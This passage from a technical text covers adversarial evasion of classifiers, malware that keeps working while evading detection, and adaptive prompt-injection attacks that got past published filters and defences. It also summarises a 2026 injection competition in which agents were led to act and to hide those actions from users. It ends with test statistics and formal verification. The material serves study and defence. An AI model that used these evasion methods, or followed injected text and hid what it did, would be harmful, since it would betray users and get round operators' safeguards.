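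The slopes of a function with respect to its inputs make up its gradient. For a linear classifier, the slope for each feature is simply its weight. For a neural network, software can calculate the slopes from the weights, much as it does in training. Training holds the file fixed and shifts the weights to reduce the error, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and shifts the file to increase it. The earliest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

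x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here L is the penalty for a wrong answer, y is the correct label, ∇ₓ L is the gradient of L with respect to the input, and ε is the size of the change to each feature. In the example, ε was 0.1. The gradient changes as the input changes, so a stronger attack called projected gradient descent starts from a slightly randomised input and takes many small steps, pulling the input back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. If this attack finds no failure, a better search might still find one. Only a mathematical proof can show that no change within the limit makes the model fail.

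### Searching with queries alone

An attacker without the weights can still measure the score's slope for each feature if the classifier returns its score. The attacker changes one feature slightly, sends the file again and checks how much the score changed. Repeating this for 1,000 features takes about 1,000 queries, but better methods need fewer because they change many features at once.

If the classifier returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the attacker learns less from each query but can still find the boundary between the two answers. With images, for instance, the attacker can blend a blocked picture with an allowed one. Testing a half-and-half blend shows which half of the range between the two contains a change of answer, and ten such halvings locate the change to within about a thousandth of the range. The attacker can then move along the boundary towards a picture that looks more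 like the blocked one. The attacker can also run a gradient search on an imitation of the classifier to produce a file that may also fool the original.

The shop can make it harder to find failures through queries by limiting how often it answers each sender and by withholding the score. Its own tester should use the weights whenever the supplier allows it, because a search with full access finds weak spots sooner and a gang may later steal or imitate the classifier. The tester needs to record the access used, because a failure that took the weights to find is weak evidence of what a dishonest customer could find in an evening without them.

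### Malware that still has to work

An attacker who changes a photograph can adjust any pixel and still have a photograph. For malware, the search has an extra condition:

find x′ with score(x′) ≤ 0.5, such that x′ still does what x did

The gradient may point toward lowering a feature that counts calls to encryption functions, but ransomware without encryption is useless. Features also depend on one another, since adding a block of data to a file changes both its length and its mix of bytes. So the tester has to search over changes to the file, such as adding unused data or compressing it again, rather than freely over the features, and compute how each change affects the score.

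Adding material is usually easier than removing it. Suppose the attacker in the linear example can only raise features, and half of the weights are negative. Only those 500 features help, and raising each by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.5, to 0.7. An image attacker keeps changes small so that people won't notice them, but nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment. The malware author can therefore raise the same 500 features by 0.2 each, which lowers the score to 0.2. The condition limits the kind of change much more than its size.

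The sandbox check is essential here, because a search that receives only the score will happily produce broken files.

### Attacks on language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a language model. At the highest level, the attacker has the weights and can calculate gradients. At the next, the attacker can send any text and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the finished output. The shop's customer has even less access, because the emailed reply doesn't show the tool calls behind it.

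Gradients are less useful for text than for images or features. A feature can shift by 0.1, but an attack on text has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of doing so. A well-known method of this kind takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a text of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly.

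These searches can be described as a loop of four steps: propose candidate texts, score them, select the best, and update the method of proposing. A fuzzer's loop is similar. In one version, a language model replaces the mutation step, reading some earlier attempts with their results and writing eight new candidates. A second model reads the target's response and rates the attempt from 1 to 10. The rating shows which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. A bare success or failure would hide that progress, just as a parser that checked all four bytes of the marker at once would hide a partial match from a fuzzer. The program then keeps the best attempt in each of many groups, which differ in length and variety, so that the pool doesn't fill up with copies of one idea.

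In another version, the attacking model makes five attempts per session and sees the response and score after each. Training then adjusts its weights to make attempts like those in high-scoring sessions more likely. People can also search by hand, reading the agent's responses and rewording their text.

The score only approximates success, so the search will also find inputs that score well without succeeding. Against one defence, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it and earned a high score without revealing much about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get 7,826 kinds of harmful output from three Anthropic models. Reading them all would hardly be possible,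 so five judge models re-examined each apparent success, and it counted only if at least four agreed.

### Why defences must face adaptive attacks

Suppose the shop buys a prompt injection filter that stops 990 of 1,000 known injection texts. The vendor may have trained it on those texts or very similar ones. An attacker won't keep sending texts that the filter blocks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses feedback from the filter to change the text until it gets through and still affects the model.

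Nasr and colleagues tested how much this matters on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The defences fell into four groups:

- Prompting: the software marks or repeats the trusted instructions so that the model pays more attention to them. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against two such defences, and the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
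- Training: developers train the model on examples of attacks. One defence had reported a 2% success rate on a standard set of agent tasks, which rose to 96%.
- Filtering: a separate model flags hostile text. The search got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.
- Secret knowledge: the software runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One defence of this type failed 76% of the time against a search with no knowledge of it, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

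The texts that got past the filters often looked harmless. Many presented the attacker's goal as a routine step the user's task required, and a filter that blocked all such texts would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and people broke every defence they faced. The participants and the automated search both attempted a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. In research on image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs broke defences far more reliably than people could. A test of the mail assistant should therefore include skilled people as well as an automated search.

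These percentages give the share of tasks for which the search eventually found a text that worked, so they don't mean that 95 out of 100 emails would succeed. One version of the attack allowed 32 sessions of five attempts per task. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the filter attacks received the filter's confidence score, which a shop could keep private. Nasr and colleagues chose this setting because they wanted to know whether the defences work at all, not how much effort it takes to break them. They add that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks. For the shop, a filter might stop the dishonest customer but not a gang that buys the same product and practises on it.

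An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but if it finds nothing, it shows only that the defence survived that particular attacker. That result is stronger evidence if the testers knew how the defence worked and tried hard to break it.

### Is it easier to detect a hostile input than to classify it?

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that detecting an altered file is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems. Filters appeal to developers partly because detection sounds easier, since a filter only has to determine whether somebody has tampered with a file, not what the file really is.

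Suppose a classifier with a built-in detector labels a normal input x correctly, and for every input within distance ε of x it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. One can then build a classifier that never raises an alarm and is correct for every input within ε/2 of x. It works like this:

1. Given an input z, run the original system. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that raises no alarm, and use the label of that input.

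If an attacker made z by moving x at most ε/2, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of z and raises no alarm. The search might find another input z′ first, but z′ is also within ε/2 of z, so it is at most ε from x. The original system doesn't mislabel any input that close to x without raising an alarm, so the label of z′ is correct.

If a detector catches all changes up to some size, then a classifier exists, at least in theory, that classifies inputs correctly despite changes half that size. That classifier would be too slow to use, because it may have to search an enormous number of inputs, so the result doesn't rule out a practical detector. But it gives testers a way to check a vendor's claims. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that had been built. It is much more likely that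 the detectors were tested too weakly than that they achieved such an advance.

The proof holds for any measure of distance, but it is of little help with prompt injection unless somebody can define a meaningful distance between two emails. For text, the argument against relying on filters is based on experiments such as those of Nasr and colleagues.

### The 2026 indirect prompt injection competition

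*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describes a competition that tested models without extra filters, in scenarios that resemble the shop's. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had agents that use tools such as email or payment functions, 15 had agents that write code and 8 had agents that operate a screen. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant fill in one piece of outside data that the agent would read. In one, an assistant looks for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing message meant to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read.

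To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then write a final reply that hid what had happened. A program checked the action from the tool calls, and a language model rated the concealment from 0 to 10. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The organisers hid the models' names to keep participants from favouring particular ones, and offered $40,000 in prizes.

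After the organisers removed duplicates, the 464 participants had made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) had succeeded. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate is 12.8% if a report counts only those submissions.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, while Opus 4.5 failed in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability.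 Attacks on tool-using agents, the group most like the mail assistant, succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

The threat model favoured attackers. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew the exact tool call they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had used. A customer of the shop would have to guess all of this. The organisers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound may not hold for the shop, because a customer can send a second email after reading the reply. A customer who wants a refund also has little need to hide the attack, since the assistant may pay before an employee looks. Participants also divided their efforts unevenly, and most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

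The organisers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. This transfer test shows whether an attack developed on one model works on another. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for its predecessor.

An attack's success on a new model depended heavily on which model it had already worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak, freely available model will often fail against a strong one, and a tester who does the same may conclude too easily that the shop's model is safe. Attacks that have worked on a strong model make a better starting set.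 Some attacks also need little adjustment between targets. A group of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

A successful attack did not always work again on the same model, so the shop's tester should run each candidate input several times before discarding it. This is rarely necessary when fuzzing a parser.

### Newer models and comparable figures

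Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. These results depend heavily on the attacker, so putting them in one ranking can mislead. Tests of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used different attackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark of strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that combines known techniques and has 100 attempts in each environment.

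| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Every attempt by a participant | 0.5% |
| Transfer test | Attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | One strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Attacks by the automated attacker | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | Attacks by the automated attacker | 1.4% |

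A fair comparison between models requires the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, allows such a comparison with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, a newer benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American AI institutes uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 5.5%. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this type of benchmark.

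Opus 5 is clearly harder to attack than Opus 4.8 by this measure. Opus 4.8 may also be better than Opus 4.5, even though both have a figure of 0.5%, because Opus 4.5's figure comes from the competition, where most attempts were failures that would never have made it into a benchmark. The published figures don't show whether Opus 5 is safer than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 either, because GPT-5.6's rates of about 3% to 4% for hidden instructions come from OpenAI's own test. VentureBeat found similar differences in the spring. Anthropic reported several kinds of test with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

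According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But the shop's assistant reads mail, has its own instructions and can pay refunds, so its tester still has to attack it with text tailored to its refund rules and to any filter in front of it.

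## Working out what a set of test results shows

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but a tester still has to work out what that result shows. With conventional code, this is often easy. If `find_order` rejects a hostile order number today, it will almost certainly reject it tomorrow, because it follows the same instructions each time. But a language model may ignore a planted note in one run and act on it in the next. Grzelak and colleagues therefore warn that a few favourable runs offer less assurance about a model than about other code.

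### Why the same test can give different results

The most obvious cause is random sampling, since the software picks each token partly by chance. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. The random choices also depend on a starting number called the seed, so a tester who fixes the seed gets the same choices in every run.

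Even at temperature 0, the way a server does its arithmetic can change the output. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference in rounding can decide which one the model outputs.

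Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With calculation routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, these routines raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of processors can also change the output, though calculating with more digits nearly removes the effect.

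These numerical effects seldom change a security result. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for prompts that small models refused or answered depending only on the batch. A manual check of 63 candidates found 17 genuine cases, or about 0.16% of the full test set. The tester should still use the server settings that the shop will use, because the rate varied between models.

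Wording often matters more. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that adding one unrelated, harmful-sounding word to a request raised refusal rates by up to 49 percentage points across eight models. Replacing one ordinary word with a synonym lowered refusals of a harmless request by up to 28 points. Typical effects were smaller. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts, although its task was unrelated to security. A tester who has tried one version of the fake staff note can't assume that a reworded version will get the same result.

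Fixing the seed removes only the variation from random sampling. The server's load can still vary, and a reworded note is a new input. A fixed seed can also make a test look larger than it is. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a comparison in which 100 attempts sent the same text at temperature 0 with the same seed, so only batching made the responses differ. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts as a check. A result far below 1 means that many attempts were repeats.

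Conventional code has unstable cases too. A test of the refund code could pass a thousand times and still miss the race condition, which depends on the exact timing of two requests. But a programmer who suspects the flaw can make the bad order happen every time by adding a pause between reading the total and recording the refund, whereas a language model has no comparable place to add one.

### What a clean test rules out

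Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get a 95% upper bound on p after a clean test, the tester finds the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. The true rate may well be zero, but a rate above 1% would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. Zero successes in 129 scenarios gives a bound of about 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one independent trial. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

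One successful attempt doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant failed the test. If the shop's limit were a 1% success rate, one success in 500 attempts would just meet it, because the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.95%.

The shop's actual requirement is that adding a fake staff note must not raise the chance of a refund request by more than one percentage point. This is harder to test because it concerns a difference between two rates. If the assistant wrongly requests refunds for about 2% of plain messages, the tester needs roughly 1,500 runs with the note and 1,500 without it just to measure the difference to within one point either way. By contrast, a single run of the program that adds up refunds on each order can reveal a violation of the $200 cap.

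The malware classifier normally gives the same file the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences, so testing a file again adds almost no information. The tester therefore needs 300 different files, and the bound then applies to files chosen in the same way.

### How small rates grow over repeated attempts

An attacker who can try k times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

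again assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to work. In the 2026 indirect prompt injection competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, ten attempts would be enough to reach about 59%. A customer can send ten emails in a few minutes.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how misleading a single reply can be. They sent 50 plainly harmful, undisguised requests to Llama 2, an old and small model. With one reply per request, a judge model found no harmful replies. With 100 replies to each unchanged request, it found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. Some of these may be false positives, since the judge could err on any of the 100 replies. The two results are compatible. If every reply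 had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, 50 single replies would usually contain no harmful ones, and 100 replies to one request would contain at least one about half the time.

### Why attempts are not independent

An average attack success rate of 1% can describe very different systems. In one, every attack works once in a hundred tries, because the model occasionally samples a reply that lets the attack succeed. In another, one attack in a hundred always works and the others never do.

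| | Every attack works 1 time in 100 | 1 attack in 100 always works |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that a randomly chosen attack works at least once in 100 tries | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that a randomly chosen attack works 5 times out of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Expected successes when the tester reruns a successful attack 10 times | 0.1 | 10 |

A tester who runs each of 100 attacks once can't tell these cases apart, because both should produce about one success. The quickest way to do so is to rerun whatever succeeded. If ten reruns all fail, the success was probably luck, and if all ten work, the attack is dependable. Rerunning some of the failures also helps, because an attack that works one time in five will often fail on its first run.

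Testers can turn the reruns into estimates. If an attack worked in c of n runs, the chance that k runs drawn from those n all succeeded is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) uses this to measure how reliably agents behave. For an attack that worked in 6 of 10 runs, the chance is about 17% that three runs all succeed and 97% that at least one does. *The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends the stricter count for finding attacks that work consistently. For an outsider who needs only one refund, though, one success in three may be plenty.

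Limiting how many messages each sender can submit reduces the danger if every attack works occasionally. If one text always works, the limit may delay its discovery, but once someone posts the text on a forum, every reader can use it on the first attempt.

The competition looks more like the second case. Dziemian and colleagues report that at least half of the reruns of successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded. If every attempt against a model had the same small chance of success, attacks that worked once would rarely have worked again. Success rates also differed between scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios, but about 12,000 attempts with a 0.5% success rate, spread evenly over the scenarios, should have broken it in about 30. Participants did not divide their effort evenly, which may explain part of the gap.

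When chances differ in this way, the formula for k attempts overstates the success of someone who keeps sending the same text. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The formula predicts about 99% over 100 attempts, but the published figure was 63%. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment on a 2024 model in which repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The formula can also understate success, because it does not allow for an attacker who learns from each reply and may improve with every attempt.

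A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more attacks and more repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between test questions from the variation between answers to one question. Applied to A attacks with R runs each, the variance of the measured average is

V(between attacks) / A + V(between runs) / (A × R)

More repeats reduce only the second term, so running 300 different attacks once each gives a better estimate of the average than running three attacks 100 times each. With only three attacks, the tester would learn a lot about those three texts but little about any others. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats wording as a further source of variation, so the tester should also reword some of the attacks.

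### Predicting success at a larger scale

Testing 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is then approximately

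1 − c × N^(−α)

The tester estimates c and α from repeated runs. A small α means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so the share that succeed grows slowly with more attempts. In one simulation, the average chance per attempt is about 9%. If every request had that chance, success within 100 attempts would be almost certain. With the spread of chances assumed in the simulation, about 74% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000.

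From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the results for 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They found that the best attack for one attempt may not be the best for many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small changes to the text was less successful than another attack at first but overtook it within 15 attempts.

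*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a clean power law, and uses a different distribution for the requests' chances of success. Both distributions may fit the first hundred attempts well, but long-run success depends mostly on the requests with very small chances, which a short test measures least well. A request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look safe after 100. The shop can reasonably use the fitted curve to plan a longer test, but extending it from 100 attempts to a million would be mostly guesswork.

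### Counting distinct bugs and counting successes

Returns from fuzzing seem to shrink quickly. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. But finding linearly more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines, so each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines.

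They explain this with a simple model of random testing. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of distinct bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose the shop's mail parser has four bugs. The most common affects one random message in 1,000, and the others affect one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. The fuzzer needs about 1,000 messages to find the first bug, and about ten times as many for each bug after that as for the one before.

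In the competition, by contrast, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. Böhme and Falk count each bug once, whereas the competition's organisers counted every successful attack except exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words in a working text and score again. Comparing the two curves therefore does not establish that a parser runs out of bugs while a language model never runs out of weaknesses.

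Counting crashes would give the parser a rising line too. After a million random messages, the four bugs would have caused about 1,111 crashes. After ten million, they would have caused about 11,110, but there would still be only four bugs. Shape of Code (2023) describes similar real data: more than 15,000 fuzzing runs on the image program JasPer found 77 distinct coding mistakes. Researchers had left the mistakes in place, so the fuzzers kept hitting them. Likewise, nobody retrained the models during the competition. For several models the line became steeper for a while, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and were reusing it.

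A fair comparison would count the model's distinct weaknesses, but there is no agreed way to do this. Two crashes share a cause if one repair to the code stops both, but two successful emails can't be traced to a shared line of code. The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and say it is unclear how to remove duplicates that follow the same strategy. A tester who used broader or narrower groups would get a different curve. The linear growth therefore shows that attacks kept working, which matters to the shop, but it doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the models had.

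### When to stop testing

Developers who fuzz a parser can stop when the fuzzer rarely reaches new code. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when the fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* suggests comparing the cost of further fuzzing with the likely cost of the vulnerabilities it would prevent.

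Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a bug after a testing campaign that has found none. As an upper bound, they use the chance that the next input reaches new code. An older method estimates this by dividing the number of branches reached exactly once by the number of inputs. The result can be far too high, because one unusual message may reach a thousand new branches together. In their example, the older estimate after 100 inputs is 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one of the branches reached exactly once, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, stopping by the older estimate wasted about seven times as much testing time as stopping by theirs.

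These calculations assume that inputs come from a fixed random process. A greybox fuzzer changes its process by keeping promising inputs, and *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* warns that estimators built for random testing can then greatly understate the true risk. The tester might have to run the fuzzer many times longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level. The same applies to an adaptive search for prompt injections, because later attempts may be much more likely to succeed than early ones.

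Testing the language model gives no useful count of new branches, and the number of successes may keep rising throughout the test, so the tester should take the stopping point from the threat model. This might be a few dozen messages for the dishonest customer, and as many as the shop can afford to imitate for the gang. The tester should fix the number of attempts before starting, because someone who checks the bound after every run and stops when it looks good will claim more confidence than the data support. The tester can stop at the first success to show that an attack is possible, but needs more runs to measure how often it works.

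### Why an average cannot bound a search

These bounds apply only to attempts produced the same way as those in the test. Suppose a tester of the linear malware classifier shifts each of a ransomware file's 1,000 features by 0.1 in a random direction. To lower the score from 1.2 to the threshold of 0.5, about 850 of the shifts would have to go the right way by chance, which is as unlikely as getting 850 heads in 1,000 coin tosses. A million random trials would almost certainly find no failure, and the upper bound would be three in a million. But an attacker who follows the gradient shifts all 1,000 features the right way and succeeds on the first attempt.

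The random test correctly measures how often random changes cause failures. But an attacker's success depends on whether a failure exists and how hard it is to find, and an average can't show either. Random testing of conventional code has the same limit. Random order numbers would almost never contain a working SQL injection, but an attacker can type one directly. With conventional code, however, a programmer can read the query and see whether any value could change its structure.

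The difference can be large for language models. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack hijacked its test agent 11% of the time. Its staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks for that particular model using one group of tasks, and tried them on tasks they had kept back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Both rates were correct for the attacks tested, but the 11% would have been a very poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

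### What a test report should state

A success rate means little without the conditions that produced it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks for results per attempt and over repeated attempts, checks that the attempts really differ, confidence intervals, and the policy for stopping after an early success. The shop's report on fake staff notes might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact version name and the test date |
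| Settings | Shop instructions, temperature, seed if fixed, tools, filters and server software |
| Attacker's access and budget | Reads the emailed replies but not the tool calls; sends each note once |
| Oracle | A program that flags any refund request on an order with no valid claim |
| Attempts | 300 different notes with one run each, a number fixed in advance; 20 reruns of any that succeed |
| Result and interval | No successes; 95% upper bound of 1% for notes produced in this way |

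Leaving out the number of attempts can reverse a conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewords a request with one that puts it in a science-fiction story. Under the original settings, rewording's success rate was 32 percentage points higher, but it could use up to 25 replies while the story had one. When both attacks were limited to five replies and rewording to a single line of revisions, the story's success rate was 50 points higher.

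## Proving properties of code and of neural networks

An attack may still succeed after many others have failed in testing. A mathematical proof can rule this out for every input it covers, including inputs no tester would have thought of. Engineers have proved properties of conventional code for decades. Researchers can now prove properties of some neural networks too, though usually much weaker ones.

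### What a proof about code delivers

The shop's refund cap is simple enough to prove by hand. Leave aside refunds that an employee approves, and suppose the permission layer keeps a recorded total for each order, starting at zero. It accepts a refund only if

total + amount ≤ $200

and then adds the amount to the total. Before the first request, the total is at most $200. If it is at most $200 before some later request, it is also at most $200 afterwards, because the code either leaves it unchanged or has just checked the new value. The recorded total therefore never exceeds $200, whatever requests arrive and in whatever order. Random testing tried thousands of sequences, while this argument covers all of them.

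But the argument is about the recorded total, and the shop cares about the money it pays out. The negative refund described earlier would make the shop pay out too much, and the proved statement would still be true. The argument also depends on the code handling one request at a time. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the best-known proof of this kind, warns on its page *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

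That proof concerns seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. For some processors, they extended the proof to the machine code. They also proved that no program can change data without authorisation if the kernel follows the specification. If the shop ran the mail parser and the payment log as separate programs on a suitably configured seL4, an attacker who took over the parser through a memory error could not alter the log.

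seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware must work as modelled. About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and devices with direct access to memory must not misbehave. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations.

These assumptions matter in practice. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. It still runs hundreds of tests for every change, partly to check that the specification describes what the developers want. An overview titled *seL4* estimates that the original proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly two person-years per thousand lines.

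### AI-written proofs of software

In 2026, AI agents sharply reduced the effort needed for such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so fuzzers had already searched them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the length of the proofs in its title. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions.

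Small teams can also do this. One researcher supervised the AI agents that wrote *SafeJIT* (2026), a JavaScript engine with a proof that extends to the machine code. The first version took about ten working days. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a five-week project in which Hickey directed agents that produced everything from application code to a processor design. No human reviewed the proofs. People don't need to read them because a program called a proof checker verifies every step.

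A proof checker can itself have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the checker used for the Signal proof. The seL4 developers consider wrong assumptions a much likelier problem than a wrong proof, and recent experience with AI agents supports this view. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that agents wrote and verified. In one case, an encoder was correct for only one set of parameters. In another, the code derived cryptographic keys with parts in the wrong order and still passed every proof. Nobody had specified the missing property, and only weaker checks such as known test values could reveal the error.

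Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a partial remedy, used in a project to verify a small operating system. Agents write specifications for individual functions, and these must fit together in the proof of one top-level theorem. The proof checker rejects the whole proof if the specifications conflict, so people can concentrate on that theorem.

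Some programs have a specification that fits in one sentence, but a malware classifier does not. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of a compression program whose developers proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original.

### A proof about a small network, worked by hand

For neural networks, researchers mostly prove local robustness instead. This is the stability requirement described earlier, that every input within distance ε of x gets the same verdict as x.

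A network with two inputs, two neurons and one output is enough to show how a proof works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁ − 0.5

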